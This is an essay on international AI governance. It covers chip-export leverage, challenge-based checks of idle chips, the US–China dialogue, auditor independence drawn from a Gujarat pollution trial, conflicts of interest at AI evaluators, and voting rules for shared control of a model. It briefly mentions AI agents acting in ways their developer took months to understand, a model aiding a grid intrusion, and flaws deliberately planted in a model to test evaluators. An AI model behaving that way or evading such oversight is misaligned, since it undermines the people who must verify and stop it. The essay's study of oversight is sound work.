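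### An agency that certifies countries

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes four connected institutions, and chips are central to the proposal. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, bases his proposal on nuclear energy, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian sites and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limits the spread of weapons.

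The system starts with national law. Companies would notify their government before any training run above a set size, currently 10²⁶ calculations, and might later need its approval. They would report on their largest data centres, protect their models against theft and submit them to independent tests before release. Belfield's second institution, an International AI Agency, would monitor whether each country's rules met a common standard. It would certify countries, while national regulators continued to deal with the companies. In later phases it would try out audits and inspections of data centres.

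A third institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give countries a reason to cooperate by allowing only those whose regimes the agency had certified to import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks this could work because so few companies make these chips. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

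This leverage is very unequal, though, because an embargo threatens countries that import chips much more than it threatens the country whose companies sell them. Exporters could stop shipments to Brazil if the agency refused to certify it, but it is hard to see what anyone could withhold from the United States in the same situation. States would make the agency's findings jointly, but the chip exporters would hold most of the power to act on them.

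Even against importers, the threat may weaken over time. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy under licence, because it was trying to develop its own. He thought China was probably still many years behind. Belfield also assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more computing power. He accepts that the institutions he proposes would make much less sense if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, ended that dependence.

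Belfield's fourth institution is a joint project between governments and companies, led by the United States and open to its allies, which would eventually take over the largest training runs. He argues that it could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one company or one country. That may be true for the allies, but China would be outside it at least until the final phase, when the partners would seek agreements with adversaries. He expects that building the four institutions could take decades.

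### An organisation that holds the chips

A more drastic plan, the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, would put most of the world's frontier computing power under one international organisation. The organisation would train the most advanced models at a few monitored sites, and states could use those models for approved purposes. The plan builds on earlier proposals such as the Multinational AGI Consortium, which would also concentrate the most dangerous AI development in a single international body.

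Because such an organisation could become tyrannical, the plan gives its members several ways to stop it. Members could vote for a pause even if its leaders opposed it. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch off the chips remotely. As a last resort, a single state could destroy a site with missiles, so the plan places the sites far from cities.

These powers make it harder for a captured organisation to keep running a dangerous model, but one frightened government could use them to start a war over a false alarm. The plan also recommends that willing states announce in advance what would lead them to intervene against countries that refuse to join. Its supporters expect this to encourage cooperation, but a targeted government might well treat the announcements as a threat and harden its data centres.

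It is also unclear why the United States or China would hand over its chips. According to the plan, racing is more dangerous for everyone, including the leader, because a rival facing permanent inferiority might escalate to nuclear weapons. A leading state that doubts its rival would escalate has little reason to give up the lead.

### What a foreign shareholder controls

A design called open global investment would give foreigners a stake without a treaty. One or more companies would develop the most advanced AI, and people, funds and governments around the world could buy their shares. The host state, probably the United States, would regulate these companies like any others and promise not to seize them. Supporters say the design relies on property law, which has lasted longer than most international organisations, and resembles how companies already raise money. They also say a rival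 government with a share of the profits would have somewhat less reason to race.

Shares can carry very different numbers of votes, however. Suppose a company issues 900 million ordinary shares with one vote each to the world, and a million special shares with 1,000 votes each to its founders. The founders then hold about 0.1% of the shares but 53% of the votes, so foreigners could own almost the whole company and still be outvoted on every decision.

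If the shares instead carry equal votes and foreign governments together hold a majority, those governments could elect directors who would hire a stricter auditor. But shareholders don't normally examine a company's unreleased products or read its internal records, so the governments would know only what the directors or the auditor told them. They would also lose money whenever a strict auditor delayed a release.

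Foreign shareholders also couldn't overrule the host state. If foreigners had owned most of Anthropic in June 2026, the company would still have had to obey the Commerce Department's letter. And if the host government wanted to keep a dangerous model running, perhaps for military use, foreign shareholders would have trouble stopping it. A foreign government could ban the model at home, complain through diplomats or sue in the host's courts. It could also seize any data centres the company had on its territory, but it wouldn't need shares to do that.

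Supporters ask critics to compare the design with its realistic alternatives. A project that the US government owned outright would exclude about 96% of the world's people from ownership, while anyone with savings could buy a share in a listed company. This is a fair point about who gets the profits, although the richest 1% hold almost half the world's wealth. It is a weaker answer to a ministry that wants to see the test results.

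The table compares the designs. "Stop" means halting a training run or taking a model out of use.

| Design | Who owns the model | Who checks it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership of bridge powers (Abecassis and colleagues) | Member states jointly | Not stated | Not stated |
| International AI Agency and chip agreement (Belfield) | Companies | National regulators and independent testers, with the agency monitoring the regulators | National regulators; chip exporters can deny a country future supplies |
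| Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy | An international organisation | The organisation, under its members' oversight | The organisation, a minority of members, or in extreme cases one state |
| Open global investment | Shareholders worldwide | The host state sets the rules | The company and the host state; other states only on their own territory |

### Why Washington and Beijing might refuse

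Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, considers cooperation on AI "near impossible" at present. It argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty, because it can regulate the industry at home at any time. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Smaller countries are less keen on strict rules because they worry about losing access to the best models.

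The argument about the United States seems too strong. Domestic regulation does nothing about Chinese models, and Bessent evidently thinks some of those are dangerous. The United States would gain from a reliable check on Chinese laboratories, and it might have to accept a similar check on its own to get one.

It has held up better as a prediction of what this administration will do. Bessent concluded that the best defence against Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. President Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. Yet Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relays a Fox News report that Trump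 said he and President Xi Jinping both wanted regulations. He may have meant separate national rules, or he may not have settled on a position.

Chatham House thinks a durable system may emerge only from a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly worse than coordinating. The Hugging Face break-in was apparently not serious enough to produce such a system. Two months later the two countries agreed to talk and to warn each other of incidents, but neither agreed to let the other inspect anything.

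China's objection depends partly on what an inspector would need to see. An inspector who had to read a model's weights would learn most of what a spy wants to know. But some commitments concern a much narrower fact, such as whether anyone is conducting a large undeclared training run. An inspector might be able to check that without learning anything about the model.

### Checking chips without seeing the model

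Belfield describes one such method, which Shavit proposed in 2023. It tests whether a chip is in use, and the auditor learns nothing about what the chip is computing. In a simple version it would work like this:

1. The operator of a data centre gives the auditor a list of its chips and states which of them are idle.
2. The auditor picks some of the supposedly idle chips at random and sends each a cryptographic challenge, a fresh problem that the chip has to work on before it can return the right response.
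3. An idle chip responds in time. A chip that is busy with something else may not.
4. If a response is late, the auditor asks the operator to explain it, and can request an inspection if the explanation is poor.

A late response is grounds for suspicion rather than proof, because the chip might be faulty or the connection slow.

The auditor can test a random sample of the chips on the idle list rather than all of them. Suppose a fraction *f* of those chips are secretly in use, and a chip in use always responds late. If the auditor tests *m* chips, the chance of catching at least one in use is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*. If 1% are secretly in use, testing 300 chips would catch at least one about 95% of the time. In a large data centre, the sample size needed hardly depends on the total number of chips, so 300 tests would do almost as well for a million chips as for a hundred thousand.

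The calculation covers only chips on the list. An operator could leave a whole building off the list, and the auditor would never send a challenge there. This is why Belfield's chip agreement begins with a unique identity for every advanced chip and a register of who holds it, followed by records of each transfer and random audits. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and secretly kept a huge weapons programme, so neither side is likely to rely on the other's list.

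The method also works poorly for chips that the operator admits are busy. A company could declare that 50,000 chips were serving customers and use them for a secret training run. The auditor would see that the chips were in use, as declared. To distinguish training from serving customers, the auditor would have to know something about the work, which is what China wants to keep confidential.

Belfield proposes the challenges for a later stage of regulation, and the register they depend on is also only a proposal. Both countries would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the chips. The treaty-grade audits that Brundage and colleagues describe, which include hardware checks, were not yet achievable in January 2026.

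Chatham House is probably right that the two countries could not sign an enforceable agreement now, but the reason it gives may not always hold. China could in principle accept a check on undeclared training without revealing its models' weights. This method would be much less useful to a ministry that wants to know whether a particular model is safe, because a chip's response time doesn't show what the model can do.

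### National institutes and the UN panel

Governments already have a loose network of AI institutes. In 2024, Belfield listed its members as Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the EU's AI Office. China was not a member, though it had committed to founding its own institute. Belfield hopes the network could grow into the International AI Agency he proposes.

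Well before that, the institutes of countries B and C could repeat the tests that A's institute had run, which would make it much harder for A to hide a bad result. They would need access to the model, however, and the network cannot compel it. Even the British institute lost its access during the Fable shutdown. Money is another limit. Chatham House notes that Britain gave its institute £100 million over two years, less than the major private laboratories spend in a week.

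The United Nations has a broader membership but less power. Its General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues summarised the panel's account of how OpenAI's agents behaved. The panel can give a government without its own institute an account of an incident from a source other than the developer or the US government, but it can't make a company or a government act on its findings. Chatham House points out that the UN generally cannot override national governments on technology, and that it lacks the speed and technical skill to keep up. The UN also works by consensus, which tends to produce agreements weak enough for the most reluctant member to accept.

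### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China control most of the world's AI computing power, so an agreement between them may matter more than either the network or the panel. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026 (China Daily, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). After Xi met Trump in Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents.

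VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to cover how to evaluate advanced models before release, how to keep humans in control, and a direct channel for serious incidents. He did not say whether the channel was working yet. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

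Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). It remains unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session by its deadline.

A delay would not prove that the dialogue had failed. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders set up a Board of Trade after their summit in May, and that it first met on 13 November, by video. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the newspaper that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chips.

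The most specific result from Shenzhen concerned weapons. Bessent said on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. But VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. An outsider could hardly verify it, since a commander who approves whatever a machine recommends is still involved in the decision.

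The incident channel is more promising because each country benefits from an early warning. But each government would decide what to report, and could report only what it knew. OpenAI took about two months to understand what its agents were doing. During that time, the American government could not have warned China, even if it had wanted to, unless it had its own people inside the company.

The United States and China are moving further apart on chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Belfield proposes offering chips to countries that accept inspection. The US has not publicly made China such an offer, so China has no prospect of better chips to weigh against the risks of letting inspectors into its data centres.

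## Do payment and appointment change what auditors report?

Someone has to choose and pay the auditors, whether a company, a national agency or a group of governments runs the checking body. Some people think the developer can do both if it does so openly. They argue that an auditor that misses a serious problem loses its reputation, and that readers who know who paid can treat the report with suitable caution. Others think an auditor will tend to please whoever can replace it, even if it discloses the relationship, so someone other than the developer must hold the money and appoint the auditor.

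Auditors worry about losing future work as well as the fee for a single job. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" An unpaid evaluator has a similar worry if it needs the developer to give it access again.

Some of the best evidence on this question comes from factories in western India.

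### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has made heavily polluting plants submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution control board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules included safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. The FRONTIER Act relies on a similar threat to keep verifiers honest.

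Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board's cooperation. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the rest carried on as before. The new rules made four changes:

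1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
3. Independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

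Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants still under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

Under the old rules, the auditors' reports were unreliable. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would pass without looking suspiciously low. Only 19% of the colleges' readings did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Some auditors probably never took the measurements, because plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of doing one properly.

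The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of auditors' soot readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't depend on attracting more honest firms.

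Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the comparison group. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the board reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mostly for plants far above the limit. The size of the fall is less certain than the improvement in reporting. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimated fall, and capping the highest readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

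The trial can't show which of the four changes caused the results, because every plant under the new rules got all of them and the sample was too small to test each separately. There are two clues: reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, and auditors whose readings the colleges had recently checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules. But neither clue comes from the random assignment, so something else could explain them.

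Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. If a central fund pays but plants still choose their auditors, plants can pick lenient ones. If the colleges check readings but plants still choose, a reputation for leniency brings auditors business. And if the state assigns auditors but pays them too little, the auditors have a reason to skip the measurements. The trial therefore supports the whole package, and gives much weaker support to an AI proposal that adopts only pooled funding. The trial also lasted just two years, and Duflo and colleagues accept that the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

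### Evidence from credit ratings

A defender of paid auditing could answer that Gujarat's auditors were obscure firms with little reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies of the big credit rating agencies, which had a lot to lose. These agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and the company that sells the debt usually pays for the grade.

Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams inside one agency that judged collateralised debt obligations, bundles of loans that investors buy in slices. One team produced the ratings and was more concerned with winning business, while the other monitored the ratings internally. The monitoring team was more accurate, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same famous agency, so its reputation evidently wasn't enough to make the ratings team as accurate.

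Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the issuers of debt and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A general difference in optimism between the agencies would not explain this variation.

Neither study assigned anything at random, so they provide weaker evidence about causes than the Gujarat study. But their findings agree, and they come from a market with a few well-known firms, where reputation should work best. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge more, even in Gujarat. They think reputation helps, but that recent American history shows it isn't enough without oversight.

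American reforms have mostly left the choice of auditor with the client. A 2002 law put the auditors of listed companies under a non-profit oversight body, which can fine them and decides who may audit. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. In 2008 the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to take payment up front. Issuers could no longer withhold the fee after a bad rating, but they could still hire another agency next time.

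### How an AI assessment differs from a pollution reading

Evaluators of AI models also have an incentive to be lenient, because a developer that chooses its evaluator can choose an undemanding one. An evaluator with too little time has to skip work, just as an underpaid auditor does, and SecureBio had only four days with OpenAI's Astra model. The remedy for these problems in auditing is harder to apply to AI.

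A second team can check an auditor's pollution reading by repeating it at the same outlet with the same equipment. If the auditor's readings are consistently much lower, the auditor is probably careless or dishonest. Assessing a model's alignment, however, can take months, and the result depends on the evaluators' access and on how skilfully they try to make it misbehave. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains that the same input can also produce different outputs because of the version, the settings or chance. If a second team reached a more negative conclusion, outsiders might not know whether the first team had been biased, less skilled or unlucky.

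Some AI tests are easier to repeat. If an evaluator measures how often a model writes working attack code, another team can run the same test many times on a frozen copy of the model and compare the success rates. A regulator could check these results much as the colleges did. But paying evaluators for accuracy on such tests could backfire if it led them to neglect the open-ended search for deception, which is harder to score.

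There are also far fewer assessments to compare. The Gujarat study had about 1,100 pairs of readings, one from an auditor and one from a college. If five frontier developers each had two full assessments a year, checking 20% would mean repeating two, too few to distinguish a lenient evaluator from an unlucky one. Random assignment would still stop developers from choosing their evaluators, but with only a handful available, a developer could often guess which one it would get.

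Planted flaws might partly replace repeat readings. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by Rahman (2012) in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something, then checks whether the inspector reports it. An authority could have a flaw trained into a copy of a model and ask an evaluator to assess the copy without disclosing the flaw. An evaluator that didn't report it might be unskilled rather than dishonest, but readers of its other reports would want to know either way. The authority would need the developer's help, or legal power over the model, to plant the flaw.

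Gujarat's plants also had more to fear from an honest report than AI developers do. In the year before the trial, the board had cut off utilities to about 10% of them at least once. No authority with similar powers backs the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI invited in, so better reports might change a developer's behaviour less than they changed the plants'.

Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. Evaluators surely need a long time to learn a frontier lab's code and procedures, which favours embedding them for long periods. However, a longer stay also gives them more time to befriend the people they are checking.

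### The safeguards on offer

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and a cooling-off period for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. They are less definite about payment, and ask only for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on their clients. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by the government and the power to revoke accreditation. If this body repeated some of the auditors' work, it could check them much as the colleges did in Gujarat.

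The AEF-1 standard helps readers judge the conditions an evaluator worked under, because they can, for example, compare SecureBio's four days with the time it says an evaluation often needs. But the standard couldn't make OpenAI give SecureBio more time.

On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators in a public letter. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton was among the signatories. They wrote that, at a minimum, an evaluator should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies or have other significant commercial business with them, and no payment or reward should depend on its findings.

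The condition on payment gives limited protection against lenient reports, because a developer could pay the same fee whatever the evaluator found and then decline to hire it again, as a debt issuer could after paying a rating agency up front. The condition on other business gives more protection, because an evaluator that could lose other contracts with the developer has a reason to be lenient even if its evaluation fee is guaranteed.

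If a pooled fund also appointed the auditors, they would not depend on the companies they audit to rehire them. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, by their estimate roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and the fund would select and pay the assessors. Assessors would have to move on from a company after a set period and would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

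This resembles the Gujarat arrangement, but the fund would choose assessors on their merits instead of at random. The weak point is the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to convene the founders and provide the first money. If companies could stop contributing when they disliked the results, the fund's managers might feel the pressure that individual auditors feel now. Taxes or a compulsory levy would be harder for companies to withhold, but would give politicians more influence over the budget.

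Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, would go further by separating three jobs that Hassabis's proposed industry body would combine:

- Writing the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. No AI company's money should pay for this.
- Building shared testing infrastructure. The industry could fund this through an engineering body such as MLCommons, so that different evaluators' results are comparable.
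- Evaluating the models. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would lead this, perhaps pairing RAND's experience of classified research with a civil-liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

The first separation addresses a problem that Gujarat's auditors didn't have, since the government set the pollution limits. If developers pay for the definition of "safe", even an honest evaluator may have to pass a dangerous model. The shared infrastructure would also make results easier to repeat.

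Nguyen and colleagues would still let developers fund evaluations, although they compare this to the credit-rating model. They would put several years of funding and model access into one agreement, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either. This would protect an evaluator from sudden retaliation better than pooled money alone, because a developer can also retaliate by refusing access. The evaluator might still become more cautious as renewal approached.

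| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | Researchers, at random | A central fund, at a fixed rate | Engineering colleges, on a fifth of readings |
| Brundage and colleagues | Apparently the developer, on standard terms | Not settled | A government-backed auditor of auditors |
| Researchers' letter | Not among its minimum conditions | Anyone, if pay doesn't depend on findings | Not among its minimum conditions |
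| Koivula and Tlaie | The fund | Developers, through the fund | Accreditation bodies, in the long run |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Public-interest institutions would coordinate evaluators | Developers could, under multiyear agreements | Not specified |

### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture sells services built on Claude, so it seems to fail the letter's condition on other business. The known terms don't suggest that its pay depends on what it finds.

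The evaluation fee may be a smaller problem than Accenture's Claude sales, which a harsh evaluation could reduce. Even if Accenture received $1 billion from Anthropic over five years, that would average only about 0.3% of its annual revenue, although losing it might matter much more to Faculty, the business that leads the work. The value of the Claude sales isn't public.

Arthur Andersen was in a similar position, earning millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts (Koivula and Tlaie). Strobl and Xia's finding about ratings also suggests that the bias would grow with the amount of business at stake.

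Pooled funding, which Anthropic favours in the long run, would reduce the conflict of interest created by the evaluation fee, but not the one created by Accenture's business selling Claude. A fund with the power to appoint evaluators could assign Accenture to a developer whose products it doesn't sell, and assign another evaluator to Anthropic. Without such a fund, Accenture could keep its evaluators' pay and promotion separate from the sales business, and publish its revenue from Claude so that readers would at least know how large the conflict was.

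### The dispute over METR

METR has gone further than most of these proposals on money. It refuses payment from AI companies and says it also can't take donations that frontier companies' employees make or direct. Most of its income comes from foundations and individuals, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It does accept large numbers of free tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models.

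CNBC reports that in August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The figures aren't quite comparable, since donors may pay out commitments over several years, but METR clearly doesn't need an evaluation fee from Anthropic.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has nevertheless questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR employs former Anthropic staff and that its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. Several of its main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risk.

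METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges (2026), who quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit, for example, would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

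The claim about investors is harder to assess. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports an allegation by the writer Kevin Bass that Anthropic shares given away by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund two philanthropic organisations that support METR. Protos did not verify the allegation. The head of one of the organisations, Coefficient Giving, said it did not receive the shares, and Moskovitz said he gets no personal benefit from them. METR's published list of supporters names neither organisation, although the list is incomplete. Even if true, the allegation doesn't show that any donor tried to influence a finding.

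METR has told its critics that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and that it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic pays for favourable findings, but it doesn't address the charge about friendships and shared offices, which could affect an evaluator's judgment without any payment.

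Some researchers think that people deeply involved in a client's interests can't be impartial even if they try. The Gujarat trial gives some reason to doubt this, because the same firms reported much more truthfully once their incentives changed. But the trial didn't measure friendship, and few of the auditors probably shared an office with the plants' managers. In a November report, METR raised alarm about Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research, which is more direct evidence that these ties don't prevent criticism, though one report can't show whether they soften it.

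Anthropic still controls the appointment. It has let six METR staff work in its offices on its equipment, and it can require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's arrangement therefore matches the financial part of the Gujarat reform but not the other part, assignment by someone other than the client.

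If a public body assigned the auditor, however, the friendships would remain, and the body might choose METR anyway because so few groups can do the work. METR could keep the people with the closest ties to Anthropic off the team that examines the company, but its staff is so small that excluding many people would leave too few who are qualified.

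## Can control be shared without deadlock or a dominant party?

If several governments appoint the auditors together, no developer can choose a lenient one. But the governments then need a rule for settling disagreements. If one government can decide for all of them, control isn't shared, and if each has a veto, the auditing body may be unable to act on a dangerous model.

### Why two parties are too few

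If a decision needs approval from any k of n parties, no party can make one alone when k is at least 2, and no party can block one alone when k is at most n − 1. Both conditions can hold only if there are at least three parties.

In a body of two, therefore, either party can decide alone if k is 1, and either can block a decision if k is 2. This would be true of a body run only by the United States and China, or by a developer and its own government. If the two took turns or tossed a coin, one party would still decide alone each time.

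If three parties share control and any two can approve a decision, no single party can decide or block alone, although two can still combine against the third. To prevent any bloc of t parties from deciding or blocking, the approval threshold k must be at least t + 1 and at most n − t, where n is the number of parties. This requires at least 2t + 1 parties, so guarding against every possible pair takes five parties and a threshold of three.

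In the example of the three ministries, country B might depend on country A for chips and always vote as A wishes. A would then control two votes out of three, and the threshold would no longer protect country C. Adding two more countries would help only if they didn't also follow A.

### A neutral third member

Two rivals could avoid both deadlock and dominance by adding a neutral third member and letting any two of the three decide. The third vote makes no difference when the rivals agree, but it settles every dispute between them, so it matters a great deal who appoints that member. If one rival does, that rival in effect has two votes. If both must agree on the appointment, either can leave the seat empty, and each can then veto the other's decisions again.

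International arbitration has a partial solution. When Iran released its American hostages in 1981, Iran and the United States agreed to create a tribunal for financial claims. Each government appoints three of the tribunal's nine judges, and those six choose the other three from other countries. If they can't agree, an outside appointing authority fills the remaining seats. The tribunal has settled thousands of claims, although in 1984 two of the Iranian judges physically attacked a Swedish colleague.

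So two hostile governments can agree to let a neutral person cast the deciding vote, at least in disputes about money. They would find that much harder to accept for a model with military value. A decision to stop a model may also have to be made within hours, whereas a financial claim can wait for years. The rivals would therefore need to fill the neutral seat before any dispute arose, and agree that its holder stays until they choose a successor.

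The neutral member would also face pressure, since most plausible candidates buy chips or use models from one of the two rivals. A panel of several neutral countries, with one drawn by lot for each dispute, would be harder to pressure in advance. But every country on the panel would need people able to judge the technical evidence.

### Votes and power

Governments that pay different shares of the cost will probably want different numbers of votes. Suppose country A has 45 votes, B has 35 and C has 20, and a decision needs 51. Any two countries can reach 51 together, but none can alone, so all three have equal power, even though A has more than twice as many votes as C.

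If the quota rises to 66, A and B can still pass a decision with their 80 votes, but A and C have only 65, and B and C have 55. Nothing can pass without both A and B, so each of them has a veto, and C's 20 votes can never change the result.

The Banzhaf index measures this difference. The American lawyer John Banzhaf used it in 1965 to criticise weighted voting in local government. The calculation has three steps:

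1. List every combination of parties that has enough votes to win.
2. For each combination, count the parties that are critical, meaning that it would lose without them.
3. Divide the number of times each party is critical by the total for all parties.

With a quota of 51, the winning combinations are AB, AC, BC and ABC. Both members of each pair are critical, but no country is critical in ABC, because any two are enough to win. Each country therefore accounts for two of the six times a country is critical, so its index is one third. With a quota of 66, only AB and ABC win. A and B are critical in both combinations, so each has an index of one half, while C is never critical and has an index of zero.

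The table gives the result for every quota above half.

| Votes needed | Winning combinations | Power of A (45 votes) | Power of B (35 votes) | Power of C (20 votes) | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–55 | AB, AC, BC, ABC | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Nobody |
| 56–65 | AB, AC, ABC | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | A |
| 66–80 | AB, ABC | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | A and B |
| 81–100 | ABC | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Each of them |

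Raising the quota can hurt small members. Here it leaves C with no power until the quota reaches 81. The same thing happened to Luxembourg in the Council of the European Economic Community from 1958 to 1972. Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes, and a decision on a proposal from the European Commission needed 12. Its vote would have mattered only if the other members in favour had exactly 11 votes between them. That was impossible because the other five members had four or two votes each, so their votes always added up to an even number.

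The index treats every combination of parties as equally likely, but real governments have allies and habits. A different index, proposed by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik in 1954, counts the orders in which parties might join a coalition. When the quota is between 56 and 65, it gives A two thirds of the power instead of three fifths. Both methods agree on which parties have no power, which is probably what a small country most needs to know before it signs.

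### Different rules for stopping and releasing

The three governments have a reason to make stopping the model easier than releasing it, for instance by letting one government stop it but requiring two to release it. If they wrongly stop it, their ministries process claims more slowly until it is running again, but if they wrongly release it and someone copies the weights, they can't get the weights back.

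The two rules can conflict, however. Suppose C stops the model on Monday. A and B could use their two votes to release it on Tuesday, and C could stop it again on Wednesday. A stop by one party is useful only if it lasts for some time even when the others object, but if it lasts indefinitely, that party has a permanent veto.

One design tries to avoid both deadlock and a dominant party. Any single government can stop the model for a fixed period, say 14 days, but only a majority can extend the stop.

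Suppose C's evaluators find that the model is helping someone break into an electricity grid's computers. C can stop it immediately, and then has two weeks to persuade A or B. That may be too short, since OpenAI took about two months to understand what its own agents had been doing. A longer period would allow a better investigation, but a groundless stop would then do more harm.

If C has no evidence and only wants to delay a competitor's product, it can still take the model offline for two weeks. If it could keep declaring stops, it would in effect have a veto. The rule therefore needs a limit, such as one stop per government per year unless a majority allows more. Even with that limit, the three governments could use their stops one after another and keep the model offline for 42 days, or about 11.5% of the year, without agreeing on a reason.

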